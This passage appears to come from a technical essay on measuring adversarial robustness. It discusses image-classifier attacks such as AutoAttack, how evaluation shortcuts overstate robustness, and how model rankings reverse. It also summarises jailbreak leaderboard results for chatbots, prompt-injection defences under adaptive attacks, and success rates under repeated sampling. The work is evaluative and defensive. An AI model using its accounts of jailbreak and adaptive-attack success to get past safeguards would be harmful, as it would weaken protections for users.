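The first two leads are proven, but the 27-point lead under attack in the third comparison does not prove that training on random substitutions helped at all.

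A certified bound on a rival model's robustness does not help prove that another model is more robust, because the rival may be more robust than the bound shows. Jones and colleagues compared their system, which reached 80.7% on SST-2, with a certified training method that reached 74.9%. They noted that their system's worst-case accuracy was also higher than the rival's accuracy on unmodified text. That accuracy is an upper bound on the rival's robust accuracy under any threat model, since an attacker can always leave the text unchanged.

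*Adversarial Frontiers* suggests a shortcut that has only half of this protection. An evaluator who has tested an established classifier with 12,000 passes per image can test a new one with 4,000, and reject it if its robust accuracy is already lower at every size of change. In the paper's example, the new classifier kept 36.0% accuracy at the standard per-pixel limit and the established one kept 66.7%. More attacks could only lower the new classifier's figure, so it would certainly lose under the same 12,000-pass test. But stronger attacks could also lower the 66.7%. The new classifier could be the more robust of the two if the established one's true robust accuracy were more than 30.7 points below its measured figure. A gap that large is unlikely for an ordinary adversarially trained classifier, though some defences that hide their gradients have had larger ones.

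Comparisons of chatbots usually have no proof for either model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 with jailbreaks assembled from 67 techniques. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5, 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

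If the scoring is right, the successful attacks prove that Grok and Gemini have weaknesses. The zeros for Claude and GPT are weaker evidence, because the evaluators tested only 1,000 of the more than 100 million combinations that the techniques can form. If those 1,000 were a uniform random sample, the evaluators could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of combinations are universal against Claude or GPT, but that would still allow about 300,000. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, and they state that passing their tests does not guarantee security.

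### A test that reads half a point too high

In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) argues that using a test that needs less compute doesn't affect comparisons if the same test is used for every model. Wang replaced the last stage of existing adversarially trained image classifiers with one that compares an image's features with a typical set for each class and picks the nearest. These typical features depend partly on what the old last layer predicts for the current batch of images. Measured robust accuracy rose in all 11 comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.6 points.

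To save computation, Wang dropped the FAB attack from AutoAttack, cut the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40, and used a quarter of the CIFAR test images. The resulting accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard.

The comparisons are unaffected only if the missing attacks and steps would have lowered the accuracy of the old and new versions by the same amount. The half-point difference is not evidence of this, because only the old versions have leaderboard scores. The difference also varies between models. For the strongest CIFAR-10 classifier, Wang reports 74.1% and RobustBench lists 73.71%. For the strongest CIFAR-100 classifier, the figures are 42.7% and 42.67%. Sampling could explain differences of this size, since accuracy on a random quarter of the images can easily be a point above or below accuracy on all of them.

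The new versions may well have larger gaps because their last stage hides gradients, as Wang acknowledges. Wang computed attacks on the old last layer and on a smooth copy of the new one, tested the images on the real model, and also ran Square. This is much better than running AutoAttack unchanged, but attacks computed on substitutes can still miss failures. Wang dropped FAB because it was less effective on these models. But FAB was much stronger than Auto-PGD on one defence in the planted-failure study, so omitting it can affect some models much more than others.

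RobustBench lists a similar case in which the apparent gain disappeared. MeanSparse is also an add-on for existing adversarially trained classifiers, and it was applied to the same two leaders.

| Classifier | AutoAttack (%) | Best known attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, with MeanSparse | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-100, original | 42.67 | 42.66 |
| CIFAR-100, with MeanSparse | 44.78 | 42.25 |

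Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to add 1.6 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100. Under a version of Auto-PGD that uses a substitute gradient for the added part, the classifier with MeanSparse scored 0.6 and 0.4 points lower than the one without it. These attacks may still overstate either classifier's robust accuracy, so the later results do not prove that MeanSparse does harm, but they remove the evidence that it helps. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack had overstated the modified classifier's robust accuracy by at least 2.5 points. An extra overstatement of that size would erase nine of Wang's 11 gains.

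A reader with access to both versions of a classifier could check the claim by running stronger attacks on the same few hundred images, including FAB, several hundred steps of gradient search and new adaptive attacks. If both versions lose about the same amount of additional accuracy, these attacks give no evidence against the original comparison. The reader could also plant failures in both versions and see whether the original attack finds the same share in each.

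The smallest gains need the closest checking because chance alone can produce them. A gain of 0.4 points on 2,500 images is a net difference of ten images. If the old and new versions gave different results on 100 images, a 55 to 45 split in the new version's favor would produce this gain, and such splits often occur by chance. The 5.6-point gain would disappear only if the new version's gap were at least 5.6 points larger than the old one's.

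### How often the order changes

Published defences can have very unequal gaps. Croce and Hein retested 49 deterministic models in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the paper that introduced AutoAttack. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one model. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those. The drops were unequal partly because the original papers had used attacks of different strengths. Still, ranking the defences by their published figures could have been badly misleading.

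The ranking of models changes much less when evaluators run strong attacks on similar models. *Adversarial Frontiers* reports robust accuracies for 30 classifiers under both AutoAttack and its own 12,000-pass attack subsets, at the standard perturbation size for each of three distance measures. These results provide 705 comparisons between classifiers for the same dataset. AutoAttack and the subsets rank the two classifiers differently in only eight comparisons, and in all eight the accuracies under AutoAttack differ by at most 0.8 points.

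Weak attacks are less reliable for ranking. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) ranked 326 ImageNet classifiers by their accuracy under FGSM and projected gradient descent. The rank correlation between this ranking and the one under AutoAttack was 0.64, where 1 would mean identical orders. Most of the classifiers had almost no accuracy under AutoAttack, so many of the changes in order are between models about equally easy to break.

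Adaptive attacks can reverse large leads among language-model defences. In the AgentDojo tests by He and colleagues, PIGuard did far better than Prompt Sandwiching against static attacks and far worse against adaptive ones. Of the 21 pairs among the seven defences, five changed order and one became a tie. The adaptive tests used a smaller and more vulnerable set of cases, which may explain some of these changes.

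*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports another reversal. On GPT-OSS-20B, the training method BCT did better than the paper's own method, ACT, against static prompt injections. But a new attacker trained against each version succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT.

Adding expert guidance to the search did not change the order of the two weaker models on the AI Security Leaderboard, Grok and Gemini. Of 500 jailbreaks that experts helped to assemble, 385 (77%) were universal against Grok and 231 (46%) against Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% in the random search. The random search had therefore understated the two models' vulnerability by very different amounts, but the gap between them was large enough to keep the order the same.

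Repeated tries can also change models' safety ranking, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found when it sampled 10,000 answers to each harmful request from five models. Suppose one model always complies with 5% of requests and never with the rest, while another has a 1% chance of complying with any request on each try. The first looks worse on a single try, with 5% success against 1%. After 1,000 tries per request, the first is still at 5% and the second is close to 100%.

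Evaluators can estimate this growth separately for each model. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a distribution to the success probabilities and extrapolates. From 100 samples, it predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

### Changes of order across sizes of attack

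The ranking of two models can also reverse when evaluators allow larger changes to the input, even if every measurement is exact, because each ranking applies to a different threat model. Suppose model A withstands only changes smaller than 0.6 on 90% of images and fails on the rest. Model B withstands changes up to 1.0 on half the images, but only up to 0.3 on the other half. At size 0.5, A is 90% accurate and B is 50% accurate. At size 0.8, A is 0% accurate and B is still 50% accurate.

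*Adversarial Frontiers* found many such changes in ranking by running AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes. With a limit on Euclidean distance, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved at least five places. With a limit on the largest change to any pixel, all ten ImageNet classifiers moved at least two. One CIFAR-10 classifier led another by 71.1% to 58.9% at the standard Euclidean size but fell behind it at larger sizes. Missing attacks probably explain little of this, since a second strong set of attacks hardly changed the order at the standard sizes.

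The effect depends on which models and sizes evaluators compare. *GREAT Score* (2023) reports a rank correlation of 0.9485 between AutoAttack's CIFAR-10 rankings at sizes 0.3 and 0.7. Changing the kind of attack can matter more. *CARBEN* (2022) tested RobustBench's ten leading CIFAR-10 models with attacks that combine small pixel changes with others, such as rotations and colour shifts. The rank correlation with AutoAttack was 0.38, or 0.16 when the attacks left out the small pixel changes. Ten models are too few to measure a correlation precisely, but AutoAttack's ranking was clearly a poor guide to the other two.

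To avoid choosing one size, *Adversarial Frontiers* ranks classifiers by their robust accuracy over the whole range of sizes. Using the whole range also affects which classifier ranks first. When attacks are limited by the largest change to any pixel, the classifier that ranks first on CIFAR-10 by this measure is only third at the standard 8 steps. Its robust accuracy there is 66.7%, and the two ahead of it have 67.9% and 67.8%. An evaluator who knows how large a change real attackers can make should compare the models at that size.
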